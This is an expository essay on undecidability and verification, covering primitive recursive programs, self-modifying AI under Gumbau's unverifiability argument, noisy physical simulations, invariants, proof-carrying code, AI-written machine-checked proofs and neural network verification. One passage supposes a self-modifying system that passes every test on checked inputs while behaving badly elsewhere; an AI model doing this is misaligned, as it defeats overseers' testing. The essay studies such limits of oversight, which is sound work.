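Some questions about programs remain undecidable even in a programming language in which every program stops. One such language allows only loops of the form "repeat k times", where the program must fix k before the loop begins. The functions that these programs can compute are called primitive recursive. The function f is still one of them, because its program only has to repeat one step of M up to n times. The answer to "Does this program stop?" is always yes in this language, but "Does it always output 0?"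 is still undecidable.

The language also can't express every computation that always stops. Let P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on be all its programs that take one number and output another, and let g(n) = Pₙ(n) + 1. We can compute g(n) by finding the nth program, running it on n and adding 1, and this always finishes because Pₙ always stops. But g differs from every Pₙ on the input n, so no program in the language computes g. An interpreter for the language's own programs would make g easy to write, so the language can't express that interpreter either. The same is true of any similar language whose programs all stop.

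This limitation matters less for simulations than it seems. A program that takes a step number t and outputs the simulated world's state at that step only has to apply the world's rule t times, so the Game of Life and the clerk's room can both easily be written in the restricted language. But writing the simulation this way doesn't settle whether the clerk will ever pull the lever, because the program stops for each t and we would still have to check every t.

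### What a checker can learn from a program that always stops

Some properties become decidable when every program stops. For example, a checker can run a program on input 0 to find out whether it outputs 0. This doesn't conflict with Rice's result about programs that always stop, because that result concerns the set of numbers a program outputs, not which input produces each number.

Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, determined exactly which properties a checker can decide. His theorem covers any class of functions f₀, f₁, f₂, … for which a single program can compute fᵢ(n) for every i and n. The class could consist of the primitive recursive functions, the functions computable in polynomial time, or those that can be proved total from a standard set of axioms for arithmetic. The checker receives a function's number i, which is equivalent to receiving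 its program.

Two kinds of test are possible. The first runs the program on finitely many inputs, which could show, for example, that its first three outputs are 0, 0 and 1. The second uses the program's position in the list. The complexity of a finite sequence is the number of the first program whose outputs begin with that sequence. Given a computable limit h(n) that never decreases and eventually exceeds every number, a checker can decide whether, for every n, the program's first n outputs have complexity at most h(n).

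This takes only finitely many checks, even though the limit must hold for every n. Suppose h(n) = n + 10 and the checker receives program number 50. The complexity of the program's first n outputs can't be more than 50, because program 50 produces them. From n = 40 onwards, h(n) is at least 50, so the limit holds. The checker only has to examine n = 0 to n = 39, and each of these checks finishes because all the programs stop.

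Hoyrup proved that every property a checker can confirm can be built from these two tests. A property is semi-decidable if and only if a program can list conditions, each specifying finitely many outputs and one complexity limit, such that a function in the class has the property exactly when it meets at least one of them. A property is decidable if and only if both it and its opposite are semi-decidable.

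Reading a program helps only a little more than running it. Hoyrup shows that if a checker can confirm a property from a program's number, it can also confirm that property from the program's outputs and any upper limit on the number.

This isn't enough to decide whether program 50 always outputs 0. It would help to know the largest number of 0s that any program up to number 50 can output before it outputs something else. If program 50 output more 0s than that, it would never output anything else, so the number would serve as a deadline like the ones in the busy beaver problem. This number exists, but no program can compute it, or an upper limit on it, for every position in the list. The list includes programs for f based on every Turing machine, and some of those machines run for an extraordinarily long time before halting.

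### All finite sizes at once

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues. He agrees that a checker can verify a system in one fixed, finite environment, but argues that a general AI needs a guarantee that covers finite hardware of every size. No checker can always determine whether such a guarantee holds.

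His argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. First-order sentences describe the members of a structure and the relations between them using "for every" and "there is". The proof translates the run of a Turing machine into a sentence about a finite grid of times and tape squares. The sentence specifies the starting tape and the machine's rules, and it requires the machine to halt at some time on the grid. Some finite grid fits this description if and only if the machine halts.

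The same is true of the clerk's room if the clerk has only n sheets of paper and sits still forever when they run out. For any particular n, the room has finite memory, so a checker can determine whether the clerk ever pulls the lever. But if the Turing machine on the instruction sheet halts, it uses only a finite amount of tape, so some number of sheets is enough. Deciding whether there is some n for which the clerk pulls the lever is therefore as hard as the halting problem.

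This is a good reason not to assume that checking a small version of a system also covers larger versions. But it doesn't refute the claim about one machine with a fixed amount of memory. If engineers know that a system will never have more than a certain amount of memory, they only need a guarantee up to that amount. A single proof can also cover every size, as it does for a clerk whose instructions never mention the lever.

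### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau wants a guarantee that covers every size because a general AI might change its own hardware and code. He represents self-modification as a rule that takes any program and always produces a new one. He then asks whether a checker can tell if the change preserves the program's status as safe or unsafe.

He proves that no checker can do this for every program when these conditions hold:

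- Both safety and the effect of the change depend only on the program's inputs and outputs.
- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and is still unsafe after the change.
- The change makes at least one safe program unsafe.

"The change preserves this program's status" is a semantic property. The program that never outputs anything has it, and the safe program that becomes unsafe lacks it, so Rice's theorem applies.

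The theorem doesn't support Gumbau's conclusion that no algorithm can determine whether a program we know is safe will still be safe after its next modification. In his own example, a program is safe if it stops on every input, and the modification makes it run forever on every input except 0. Every safe program then becomes unsafe, so a checker that only receives safe programs can always answer "no". The theorem holds in this case only because its checker must also handle programs whose safety is unknown.

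The conclusion is correct for some other changes. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 on input 0, and a change makes the program respond to 0 as it used to respond to 1. Given any machine M, we can write a program that outputs 0 on input 0 and, on input 1, runs M and outputs 0 if M halts. We know this program is safe before the change, but it is safe afterward if and only if M halts.

If every program has to stop, as Melo and colleagues propose, a checker can answer this question by running the program on 1. But the question becomes undecidable again if we ask about all future modifications. Suppose each change shifts the program's responses by one place, so that its new response to n is its old response to n + 1. After k changes, the program's response to 0 is the original program's response to k. So the system stays safe forever if and only if the original program always outputs 0,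 and the function f shows that no checker can always determine this.

Testing the system after each change doesn't solve the problem either. Gumbau describes a system that, after t changes, behaves well on the inputs from 0 to t and badly on all larger ones. If the tester tries exactly the inputs from 0 to t each time, the system passes every test but is never safe. A tester who only looks at those outputs can't detect this, though someone who read the system's code could.

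Gumbau also argues that using one AI to supervise another leads to an endless regress, because an adequate supervisor would have to be as general as the system it supervised and would need its own supervisor. But a counter or an output filter, such as an ethical governor for robots, doesn't have to predict everything the system might do.

Gumbau's broadest conclusion, that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, is too strong. Suppose a system can rewrite any part of itself except an output filter, and every output must pass through that filter. Its behaviour can keep changing forever, and we can still prove that it will never release an output that the judge rejects. Gumbau accepts that his theorem may not apply if the system can make only certain kinds of changes, though he regards this as giving up some of the system's ability to improve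 itself.

A limit on total memory also makes the question decidable, even if the system can rewrite all of its code. The code is part of the memory, so a closed system with M bits has at most 2^M combinations of code and data. Every version of itself that it will ever create appears within the first 2^M steps, so a checker with enough time can examine them all.

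## Do noise and limited precision make simulated physics decidable?

A limit on memory makes every question about a closed simulation decidable. But the laws of physics usually describe positions with real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, so the position of a single ball on a table could hold as much information as an endless tape. Measuring instruments can read only a few of those digits, and noise constantly changes the later ones. If this destroys the information they hold, it might also remove the undecidability.

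### A tape in the digits of a position

Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed how a point moving around a square can carry out any computation. The point's two coordinates hold the two halves of a Turing machine's tape. The first digits of y give the machine's internal state and the symbol under its head, and the later digits give the symbols to the right. The digits of x give the symbols to the left, starting with the nearest.

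We can work through a small decimal version by hand. Suppose a machine adds one more 1 to a row of 1s. The digit 2 means "working" and 3 means "halted", and the machine has two rules:

- If it is working and reads 1, it moves one cell to the right.
- If it is working and reads 0, it writes 1 and halts.

If it starts at the first of two 1s, the point moves as follows:

| Step | x | y | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
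| 0 | 0 | 0.211 | working, reads the first 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.21 | working, reads the second 1 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.20 | working, reads 0 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.31 | halted, with three 1s on the tape |

Each rule is a simple movement of part of the square. The first applies when y is at least 0.21 but less than 0.22:

new x = (x + 1)/10, new y = 10(y − 0.21) + 0.2.

This squeezes a strip of the square to a tenth of its width, stretches it to ten times its height and moves it. The second rule applies when y is at least 0.20 but less than 0.21, and adds 0.11 to y. The machine halts when the point enters the band where y is at least 0.3 but less than 0.4.

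A universal machine needs more rules of the same kind. Whether the point ever enters the halting region is then undecidable, even if its starting coordinates are fractions that we know exactly. Moore also described a physical version, in which a particle bounces between mirrors in three dimensions. Two parabolic mirrors with the same focus do the stretching and squeezing by widening or narrowing a beam of possible paths.

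### Why this is not chaos

If the small machine starts with y = 19/90, or 0.2111..., which represents an endless row of 1s, it never halts. If the row has only a thousand 1s, the starting point matches the first one to a thousand decimal places, but the machine halts at step 1,001.

This sensitivity is typical of chaos. Each step moves the distant digits one place closer to the front, so an error in y grows tenfold, and predicting t steps ahead takes about t digits. But if we had all the digits, prediction would be easy, since we would only have to find the first 0. Moore makes the same point about the horseshoe map, a standard example of chaos that only shifts digits. After t steps, the digit in place i is the one that started in place i + t.

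Knowing every digit of a universal machine's initial state isn't enough to decide every question about its long-term behavior. Errors in that state also need not grow exponentially. In one of Moore's examples, the digits shift back and forth irregularly, and errors grow more slowly.

### Billiards, fluids and quantum systems

Miranda and Ramos (2025) showed in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* that one ball on a flat table with fixed walls can simulate any Turing machine. They encode the tape as a number between 0 and 1, whose base-3 digits come alternately from the right and left halves of the tape. Each position k of the machine's head has its own interval, of length 3^−(1+|k|), which contains a shrunken copy of this code. Parabolic walls send the ball from one interval to the next, and other walls deflect it in different directions depending on whether the machine reads 0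 or 1.

These other walls need infinitely many wiggles, which become smaller and smaller. If the number line from 0 to 1 takes up a metre of the table, the interval for head position 30 is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres long, roughly the width of a proton. The ball must also be a perfect point that starts in exactly the right place.

Like the ball, a particle drifting in a fluid can simulate a computation. In 2021, Miranda and three colleagues designed a steady flow that carries a floating object into a certain region if and only if a machine halts (Quanta Magazine, *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability*, 2025). The fluid had no viscosity (internal friction) and filled a curved three-dimensional space. In *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025) found steady flows with viscosity that can also simulate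 a universal machine, again in specially chosen curved spaces.

OpenAI released another construction in October 2026, among hundreds of AI-written papers. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) explains that it uses an ordinary flat space, a box whose opposite faces join, and works for any fixed viscosity that a program can compute. The fluid starts at rest, and a force is designed to stir it so that a marked particle enters a chosen region if and only if the machine halts. The force stops changing after time 1, so it doesn't have to feed in the computation step by step. But the construction tolerates no error in the particle's position.

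The quantum system in Matsuura (2025), in *Undecidability of Hitting Times in Computably Described Quantum Dynamics*, doesn't depend on distant digits. A hitting time is the first time at which a measurement would find the system in a target state with at least some chosen probability, such as 90%. Matsuura's system contains a universal machine whose steps are all reversible, along with one extra bit. Its law repeats two stages, each lasting one unit of time:

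1. Flip the extra bit from 0 to 1.
2. Carry out one step of the machine and flip the bit back to 0.

After 2n units of time, the machine has taken n steps. The probability of finding the target state eventually reaches 1 if the machine halts and is always 0 if it never halts. So no program can determine, for every starting state and target, whether the hitting time is finite, even though the law is the same in every case.

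The idealised system has infinitely many possible states, unlimited time and no errors. If each step had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a run of ten million steps would almost certainly contain a mistake. A slightly inaccurate measurement would not matter, though, because the probability either stays at 0 forever or eventually becomes 1.

A construction like this shows something about physics only if the physical system does the computing. Miranda and Ramos describe how someone could cheat by first finding out whether a machine halts and then building a table that sends the ball to the corresponding exit. To rule this out, they require that the ball reproduce every step of the machine and that a program be able to write down the exact starting point for any input.

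### Can smooth systems compute reliably?

In Moore's scheme and the billiard, each configuration of the machine corresponds to a single point, so a tiny error could ruin the computation. Cotler and Rezchikov (2024), in *Computational Dynamical Systems*, require some margin for error. They call a simulation robust if each configuration corresponds to a region around the ideal point, and every point in that region moves into the region for the machine's next configuration. The margin can differ between configurations. The translation between configurations and regions must also be easy to compute.

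Many physical systems fail this test because they preserve volume. Without friction, a set of possible states can change shape, but its total volume stays the same. The rule in the small example also preserves area, since it stretches tenfold in one direction and squeezes tenfold in the other. Cotler and Rezchikov prove that no system of this kind can robustly simulate a universal machine if its total volume is finite:

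1. A universal machine can count 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, so there must be a separate region for each number.
2. The system moves each number's region into the next number's region. Since volume is preserved, each region must be at least as large as the one before.
3. Infinitely many separate regions that are all at least as large as the first can't fit into a finite volume.

This rules out a robust version of the 2021 fluid flow. The same reasoning applies to a frictionless ball on a finite table.

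Cotler and Rezchikov also rule out Axiom A systems as universal machines. This class includes the most thoroughly chaotic systems, as well as those whose overall pattern of motion survives any small change to their laws. A universal machine can store any one of n different messages forever, however large n is. To do this, an Axiom A system would need n separate regions that each map into themselves, and each region would have to contain at least one of the "basic sets" around which all long-run motion takes place. An Axiom A system has only finitely many basic sets, so it can't have enough of these regions when n is large.

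These theorems don't cover all smooth systems. Cotler and Rezchikov also construct a smooth, reversible map of a disc that robustly simulates a universal machine. The map doesn't preserve area, so it can fit infinitely many regions into the disc by making them smaller and smaller, which means the margin for error has no minimum size. They conjecture that typical smooth systems can't robustly simulate a universal machine, but have proved this only under extra assumptions.

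In *The Computational Capacity of the Logistic Family*, Rojas and Yampolsky (2026) determined what is typical in one well-known family, the logistic maps. Each map replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with ax(1 − x), where a is a fixed setting from 0 to 4. Starting from 1/2, each step is recorded as 1 if the new number is at least 1/2, and as 0 otherwise. The problem is to decide whether a given string of 0s and 1s ever appears in this record. If a = 3.2, the numbers begin 0.8, 0.512, 0.7995..., 0.5129... and never fall below 1/2, so no string containing a 0 ever appears.

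For some computable settings, these questions are as hard as the halting problem. Rojas and Yampolsky prove that the map is chaotic at every such setting, and that a setting chosen at random has zero probability of being one of them. For almost every setting, a program that can look up the setting's digits can answer these questions in polynomial time. But different settings may need different programs, so the theorem doesn't provide a single program that works for all typical settings.

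### When a small disturbance does not change the answer

In Cotler and Rezchikov's definition, errors affect only the starting point. Another approach adds noise at every step. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, uses a definition of this kind. Suppose a system's law moves a point from x to f(x). In the ε-perturbed system, the point can land anywhere less than ε away from f(x). A target y is reachable with noise ε if at least one of the possible paths from x comes within ε of y. The system is robust if, for every x and y,

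y is reachable without noise if and only if it is reachable with noise ε for every ε > 0.

A path without noise is also one of the possible paths with noise, so half of this condition is always true. The other half requires that if a system never reaches y without noise, it also can't reach y at some noise level above zero, however low. A robust "no" is therefore a stronger guarantee than a robust "yes", because no disturbance up to that level could cause the event, while noise might still prevent an event that would otherwise happen.

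The small machine isn't robust when it starts with an endless row of 1s. Without noise it never halts, but any disturbance, however small, could change some distant 1s to 0s, and the machine would halt when it reached them.

If a system is robust, its laws are computable and its space is bounded, a checker can settle reachability by alternating between two searches. (The law must also have a known limit on how sharply it can stretch distances.)

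- The first search runs the system without noise and stops if it reaches y.
- The second search tries ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For each value, it divides the space into finitely many tiny cells and works out which cells the point could move between. It stops if no chain of moves leads from x to y.

If the system reaches y, the first search will stop. Otherwise, robustness guarantees that the second will stop at some noise level.

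This can still take an enormous amount of computation. With 100 binary digits for each of two coordinates, there are 2²⁰⁰ cells, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Suppose that x and y have descriptions of length n, and that noise of size 2^−q(n) would not change the answer, where q is a polynomial. A checker then needs only about q(n) binary digits for each coordinate, so the problem is much like predicting a simulation with finite memory. Earlier researchers showed that reachability in such systems is in PSPACE if f is also quick to compute. Blanc proved that it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, and obtained a similar result for continuous-time systems.

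There is another difficulty, which is that we may not know whether a system is robust. No checker can always determine whether the condition holds for a given system, x and y. If one could, we would be able to decide reachability even in systems that aren't robust:

1. If the checker said that the condition holds, we could run the two searches, and one of them would stop.
2. If it said that the condition fails, we would know that the system never reaches y, because the condition can fail only when y is unreachable without noise.

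A related question is undecidable even for quite simple laws. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) shows that no program can always determine whether a system whose laws are polynomials with all terms of the same degree will settle to its resting state from every starting point.

We can still run the two searches without knowing whether a system is robust. If either search stops, its answer is correct, but they may both run forever.

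### Which kinds of noise can a computer survive?

Ordinary computers work despite noise because they correct small errors. A chip might represent 0 by a low voltage and 1 by a high one, and its circuits push a slightly wrong voltage back towards the right level. A simulated computer could also correct its errors, so whether noise makes its behaviour decidable depends on the type of noise and how much space the computer has.

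A noisy system can reliably distinguish only finitely many states if its space is bounded and has a fixed number of dimensions, and the noise is equally strong everywhere. Cotler and Rezchikov note that most of its properties then become computable. They also describe research on systems that only have to work when the noise is weak enough, with no single noise level that all of them must tolerate. These systems can robustly decide exactly the same questions as ordinary programs that always stop.

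In an unbounded space, by contrast, a computer can store more information by spreading out instead of using finer and finer digits. According to Rojas and Yampolsky, Daniel Graça and Ning Zhong proved that even some one-dimensional systems can robustly simulate Turing machines in such a space. Similarly, if smudges never make a 0 look like a 1, the clerk with endless paper can carry out any computation correctly, and it is still undecidable whether he will ever pull the lever.

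Large random errors have a different effect. Suppose a simulated world has M bits of memory, and each bit has a small chance p of flipping at every step, independently of the others. If there is any state in which someone pulls the lever, the chance of jumping straight to it is at least p^M at each step. Given unlimited time, someone will therefore pull the lever with probability 1. The question is now decidable, but the answer is the same whatever the clerk intends. It would be more useful to ask how likely someone is to pull the lever by a certain date, which can be calculated in finite time if p is known.

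### The physical system and the rounded program

A program that simulates a physical system usually keeps only a fixed number of digits, and this can change the outcome. Suppose we simulate the small machine with an endless row of 1s, on which it never halts, but keep only ten decimal places. The program stores y as 0.2111111111, runs out of 1s and halts at step 10. With a hundred decimal places, it halts at step 100. A checker can correctly determine that every rounded version halts, but that answer is wrong for the original machine.

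For a fixed number of steps, we can avoid this problem by keeping enough digits. *Correspondences in Computational and Dynamical Complexity I* (Everett, 2026) studies systems for which a program can calculate the state after k steps to within 2^−r, in time that grows only polynomially with k and r. The logistic map is one of them. We can therefore calculate the exact system's state at step 1,000,000 as precisely as we like. This also tells us whether the state is inside a given region, unless it is exactly on the boundary, in which case we may never be able to tell. But a chaotic system generally needs more digits as k grows, so no fixed number is enough for every step.

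Researchers disagree about how much undecidability in idealised systems matters in practice. In Quanta Magazine's article, the physicist Karl Svozil objects that perfect knowledge of a system is impossible. Wolpert calls the results profound but says they "ultimately have no implications for humans". Moore thinks it is a mistake to dismiss infinite problems just because life is finite. According to the article, climate scientists have to model the ocean as a continuous fluid because nobody could track every molecule.

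Svozil's objection is a good one for predicting a real ocean, since forecasters need only limited accuracy up to some date. It doesn't help someone who wants a method for solving every problem about the idealised equations, because undecidability rules out such a method however accurate our instruments are.

When we ask about a simulated mind, we usually want to know what the program itself does. If a rounding error sends a storm into the simulated valley, the people there experience the storm, even if the exact equations would have sent it out to sea. The guarantee for closed simulations with finite memory also covers the effects of rounding, but it no longer applies if the program can keep adding memory to store more digits.

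## What can be proved about one particular mind without a general procedure?

Limiting a simulation's memory makes every question about it decidable, but the check could take far longer than the age of the universe. We can also leave the simulation unchanged and drop the requirement that the checker work for every program. Someone who wants to know whether one simulated person will ever pull a lever only needs a method that works for that simulation.

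### Three demands on a checker

An ideal checker would always stop, never give a wrong answer and never answer "don't know". No checker for arbitrary programs can do all three, but it is easy to satisfy any two:

- A checker that approves everything always stops and never answers "don't know", but it is often wrong.
- A checker that runs the program until something bad happens is never wrong and never answers "don't know", but it may run forever.
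- A checker that answers "don't know" to everything always stops and is never wrong.

The last of these is useless as it stands, but it becomes useful as people add ways to approve programs, and most practical verification tools are improved versions of it. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, define a verifier as a program that always stops and answers either "true" or "don't know" about a given statement. A verifier is sound if every "true" is correct, and Yudkowsky required the same of a nonperson predicate.

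They also prove a version of Rice's theorem for verifiers. If the statements concern only a program's inputs and outputs, and at least one of them holds for some programs but not others, then every sound verifier will sometimes return "don't know" for a true statement.

### A keeper and a reservoir

Suppose a simulated keeper looks after a reservoir above the valley. The water is 5 metres deep at the start, and each day goes as follows:

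1. If the water is at least 8 metres deep, the keeper opens a gate and lets out 3 metres.
2. Rain adds 0, 1 or 2 metres.

The valley floods if the depth reaches 10 metres. The rain comes from outside the simulation, with three possibilities each day, so there are more than 10²⁰ possible histories after 42 days. A short proof covers all of these histories, which are too many to test individually.

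The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true each time the program goes round its loop. Here the invariant is "the depth is between 5 and 9 metres":

- At the start, the depth is 5 metres.
- If the depth is 5, 6 or 7 metres, the gate stays shut, and the rain leaves a depth between 5 and 9.
- If the depth is 8 or 9 metres, the keeper lowers it to 5 or 6, and the rain leaves a depth between 5 and 8.

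The valley therefore never floods, however long the simulation runs. The deciders for five-state Turing machines used the same kind of argument. *Program Verification* describes the general method, which is to attach assertions to certain points in a program and examine every path from one assertion to the next. Each path produces a formula to prove, called a verification condition. The keeper's loop has two paths, one with the gate shut and one with it open.

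The hard part is finding the invariant. For example, "the depth is never exactly 10 metres" is true, but it doesn't work as an invariant. From a depth of 11 metres, the keeper would lower the water to 8 and the rain could bring it back to 10. The depth never reaches 11, but the statement doesn't rule that out, so we need a stronger statement.

The proof still holds if the keeper also spends his afternoons working through a Turing machine's rules by hand, as long as the gate doesn't depend on the result.

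### How a program can find an invariant

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s, can find some invariants automatically. It runs a program on rough descriptions of its data instead of exact values. If each description is an interval, the analysis of the keeper goes like this:

| Round | Depth before the day | Depth after the day | All depths so far |
|---|---|---|---|
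| 1 | 5 | 5 to 7 | 5 to 7 |
| 2 | 5 to 7 | 5 to 9 | 5 to 9 |
| 3 | 5 to 9 | 5 to 9 | 5 to 9 |

The third round adds nothing new, so the analyser stops. It has found the invariant without help.

Some intervals would keep growing. If the keeper also counted the days, the analyser would get 0 to 1, then 0 to 2, and so on. To make sure the analyser stops, its designers let it jump to a wider description, such as "0 or more", which is still correct but contains less information.

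Now suppose the keeper writes the depth in two notebooks every evening, and opens a floodgate if the two entries differ. The entries never differ, so this program is safe too. But the analyser records only that each entry is between 5 and 9, so it can't rule out a 5 in one notebook and a 9 in the other, and it returns "don't know".

An analyser that also tracked relations between values could record that the entries are equal, but it would need more computation and would still fail on other programs. Cousot and colleagues prove that a sound analyser can't always find the strongest true statement that its descriptions allow, with the same exception for trivial statements.

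Cousot and colleagues also compare analysers, which find a statement, with verifiers, which check one that somebody else supplies. We can always turn an analyser into an equally powerful verifier. If there are finitely many possible statements, we can also turn any reasonable verifier into an analyser by trying every statement. They prove that no general method does this when there are infinitely many, as there are with intervals.

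### When the builder must supply the proof

A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A checker can test the lines one at a time, so it always stops and determines whether the proof is valid.

A program can search for a proof by trying all possible proofs in order of length, but if there is no proof, the search never ends. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* explains why we can't just stop at some maximum length. The maximum would have to be long enough to include a proof of halting for every n-state machine that halts. No program can compute such a length for every n, for the same reason that none can compute the busy beaver number S(n).

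In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, in which the builder of a program also supplies a proof that the program is safe. The recipient runs a proof checker and refuses any program whose proof is missing or faulty, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the builder or find an invariant. For the keeper with two notebooks, the builder would supply the invariant "the entries are always equal", which is easy to check.

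This doesn't make safety decidable. The recipient will still refuse some safe programs, including some that can't be proved safe from the chosen axioms. But builders can avoid such programs by choosing designs that are easy to reason about. According to *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, people who use this method write the program and its proof together, and often restrict the program severely to make the proof possible.

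Proving things about a program's parts doesn't always tell us how the whole program will behave. The essay gives a ten-line program that receives a number and, if it is even and greater than 2, looks for two primes that add up to it, crashing if there are none. Its test for primes is easy to prove correct, and the rest is a simple loop, but proving that the program never crashes would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture. A simulated mind made of well-understood parts could be just as hard to predict.

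The recipient must also trust the proof checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have found bugs in the part of Lean that checks proofs. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. Some trust is still necessary, because Lean's official checker verified that proof, and the proof assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. But a false proof would now have to pass several separately written checkers.

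### How far machine-checked proofs have reached

For decades, the main obstacle was the amount of work. *PROMISE* (2026) names three landmark projects: the seL4 microkernel, the FSCQ file system and the CertiKOS operating system. seL4 is the core of an operating system, the part that controls what other programs may do. Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced its proof in 2009. The proof took about 20 person-years and ran to about 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of C code, or roughly 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

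In April 2026, *PROMISE* still judged that language models were far from being able to help with large projects like these. This changed within months:

- In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, or about 1.5 million per library. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.
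- In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, announced that Google DeepMind's agents had written over three million lines of Lean. These verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to individual machine instructions.

AI suits this work because a proof checker can reject its mistakes. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a language model as a tireless but fallible source of candidate proofs and invariants. It also warns that people must review specifications, the formal statements of what a program should do, more carefully than ever. A checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run certain tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

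### Can we verify a mind that nobody designed?

The keeper's program contains an explicit rule for the gate. A neural network's behaviour depends instead on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. The network may have no line of code that states a rule such as "open the gate at 8 metres", so there may be no obvious invariant.

The simplest networks are feedforward networks, in which signals pass through the layers once. Many of their units are ReLUs, which output max(0, x) when they receive x, so each ReLU is either "on" and passes x along or "off" and outputs 0. A typical question is whether any input in a given region leads to an output in some forbidden region. If we know which ReLUs are on, the network is a set of linear equations and the question is easy to answer. But 300 ReLUs have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns.

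This question is NP-complete. A proposed bad input is quick to check, but unless P = NP, no method can quickly find one or rule one out for every network. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the result holds even if the weights take only three values. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) showed the problem remains in NP for any activation function made of straight-line pieces.

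Many actual cases are much easier than the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 13 tools tried to prove or refute properties of networks within a time limit. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, and the runner-up settled 3,108. The leading tools combine a method related to interval analysis but more precise with a search that splits difficult cases into smaller ones.

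The largest network had 138 million weights, but the vision transformers, which are related to language models, had only about 70,000. For the transformers, the tools had to prove that an image's classification would stay the same if no pixel changed by more than 1/255 of its range.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one result that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. In the long term, the organisers want every tool that reports "no counterexample exists" to supply a proof.

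Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, much as programmers restrict a program to make a proof possible. One network in the competition's benchmarks classified 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly. A tool could prove for 66.0% of them that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel would make the answer wrong. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

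### Networks with memory

Recurrent networks feed their own state back into the next step, so they can run indefinitely. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that every non-trivial property of the function such a network computes is undecidable. (This is Alexander Wolpert, not the David Wolpert who studied the simulation hypothesis.)

The theorem is correct, but it has little to do with learned minds in particular. Its model of a network has infinitely many registers, each of which can hold a number of any size, and instructions for adding 1, subtracting 1 and jumping to another instruction. These are enough to compute anything a Turing machine can, even without the vector operations that make the model a neural network. The undecidability therefore comes from the unlimited memory.

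A network described by D numbers of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states, so questions about it are decidable. But a network with 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each can have as many as 2^16000 states.

The same is true of transformers, the networks behind most language models. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask whether a given transformer accepts at least one input. Many safety questions have this form, such as whether a spam filter would ever accept a message containing certain warning signs. They prove that this is undecidable for idealised transformers with unlimited precision, and even for those whose precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It is decidable when the numbers have a fixed size, but no polynomial-time method can always answer it, whether or not P equals NP.

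*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) finds undecidability in an even simpler model, one with no information about word order. The proof uses the same connection to whole-number equations that rules out a perfect consciousness detector.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied fixed-precision transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other. A small transformer of this type can check that its input is a correct record of an enormous count. For each n, they construct one whose size grows polynomially with n, but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, which is about 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10. Finding an accepted input by trying inputs in order of length is therefore infeasible. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts anything is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable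 with exponentially growing memory.

Language models also write text and then read it back, so they can use the text much as a Turing machine uses its tape. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove that even transformers with the usual type of attention can carry out any computation if they have unlimited room for this text.

| Network | Does any input lead to a given output? |
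|---|---|
| Feedforward, with ReLUs | decidable, NP-complete |
| Recurrent, unlimited memory | undecidable |
| Recurrent, fixed precision | decidable |
| Transformer, unlimited precision | undecidable |
| Transformer, fixed precision, one position attended to | decidable, EXPSPACE-complete |
| Transformer that writes and rereads unlimited text | undecidable |

A real language model has fixed precision and can read only a limited amount of text at once, so questions about its next output are decidable. But if it can read a million tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, it has about 10^5,000,000 possible inputs, so a useful proof would have to cover huge groups of them at once, as the keeper's invariant covers different histories of rain. Bergsträßer and colleagues judged in 2025 that transformers were still "largely out of reach" for practical verification.

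### Does a trade-off rule out certifying an AI?

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, first posted in March 2026, argues that no method of certifying AI systems as aligned can have three properties together:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system.
- Tractability: it finishes in polynomial time.

This resembles the earlier trade-off between always stopping, never being wrong and never answering "don't know", except that here the method must be fast, which is a much stronger requirement than always stopping.

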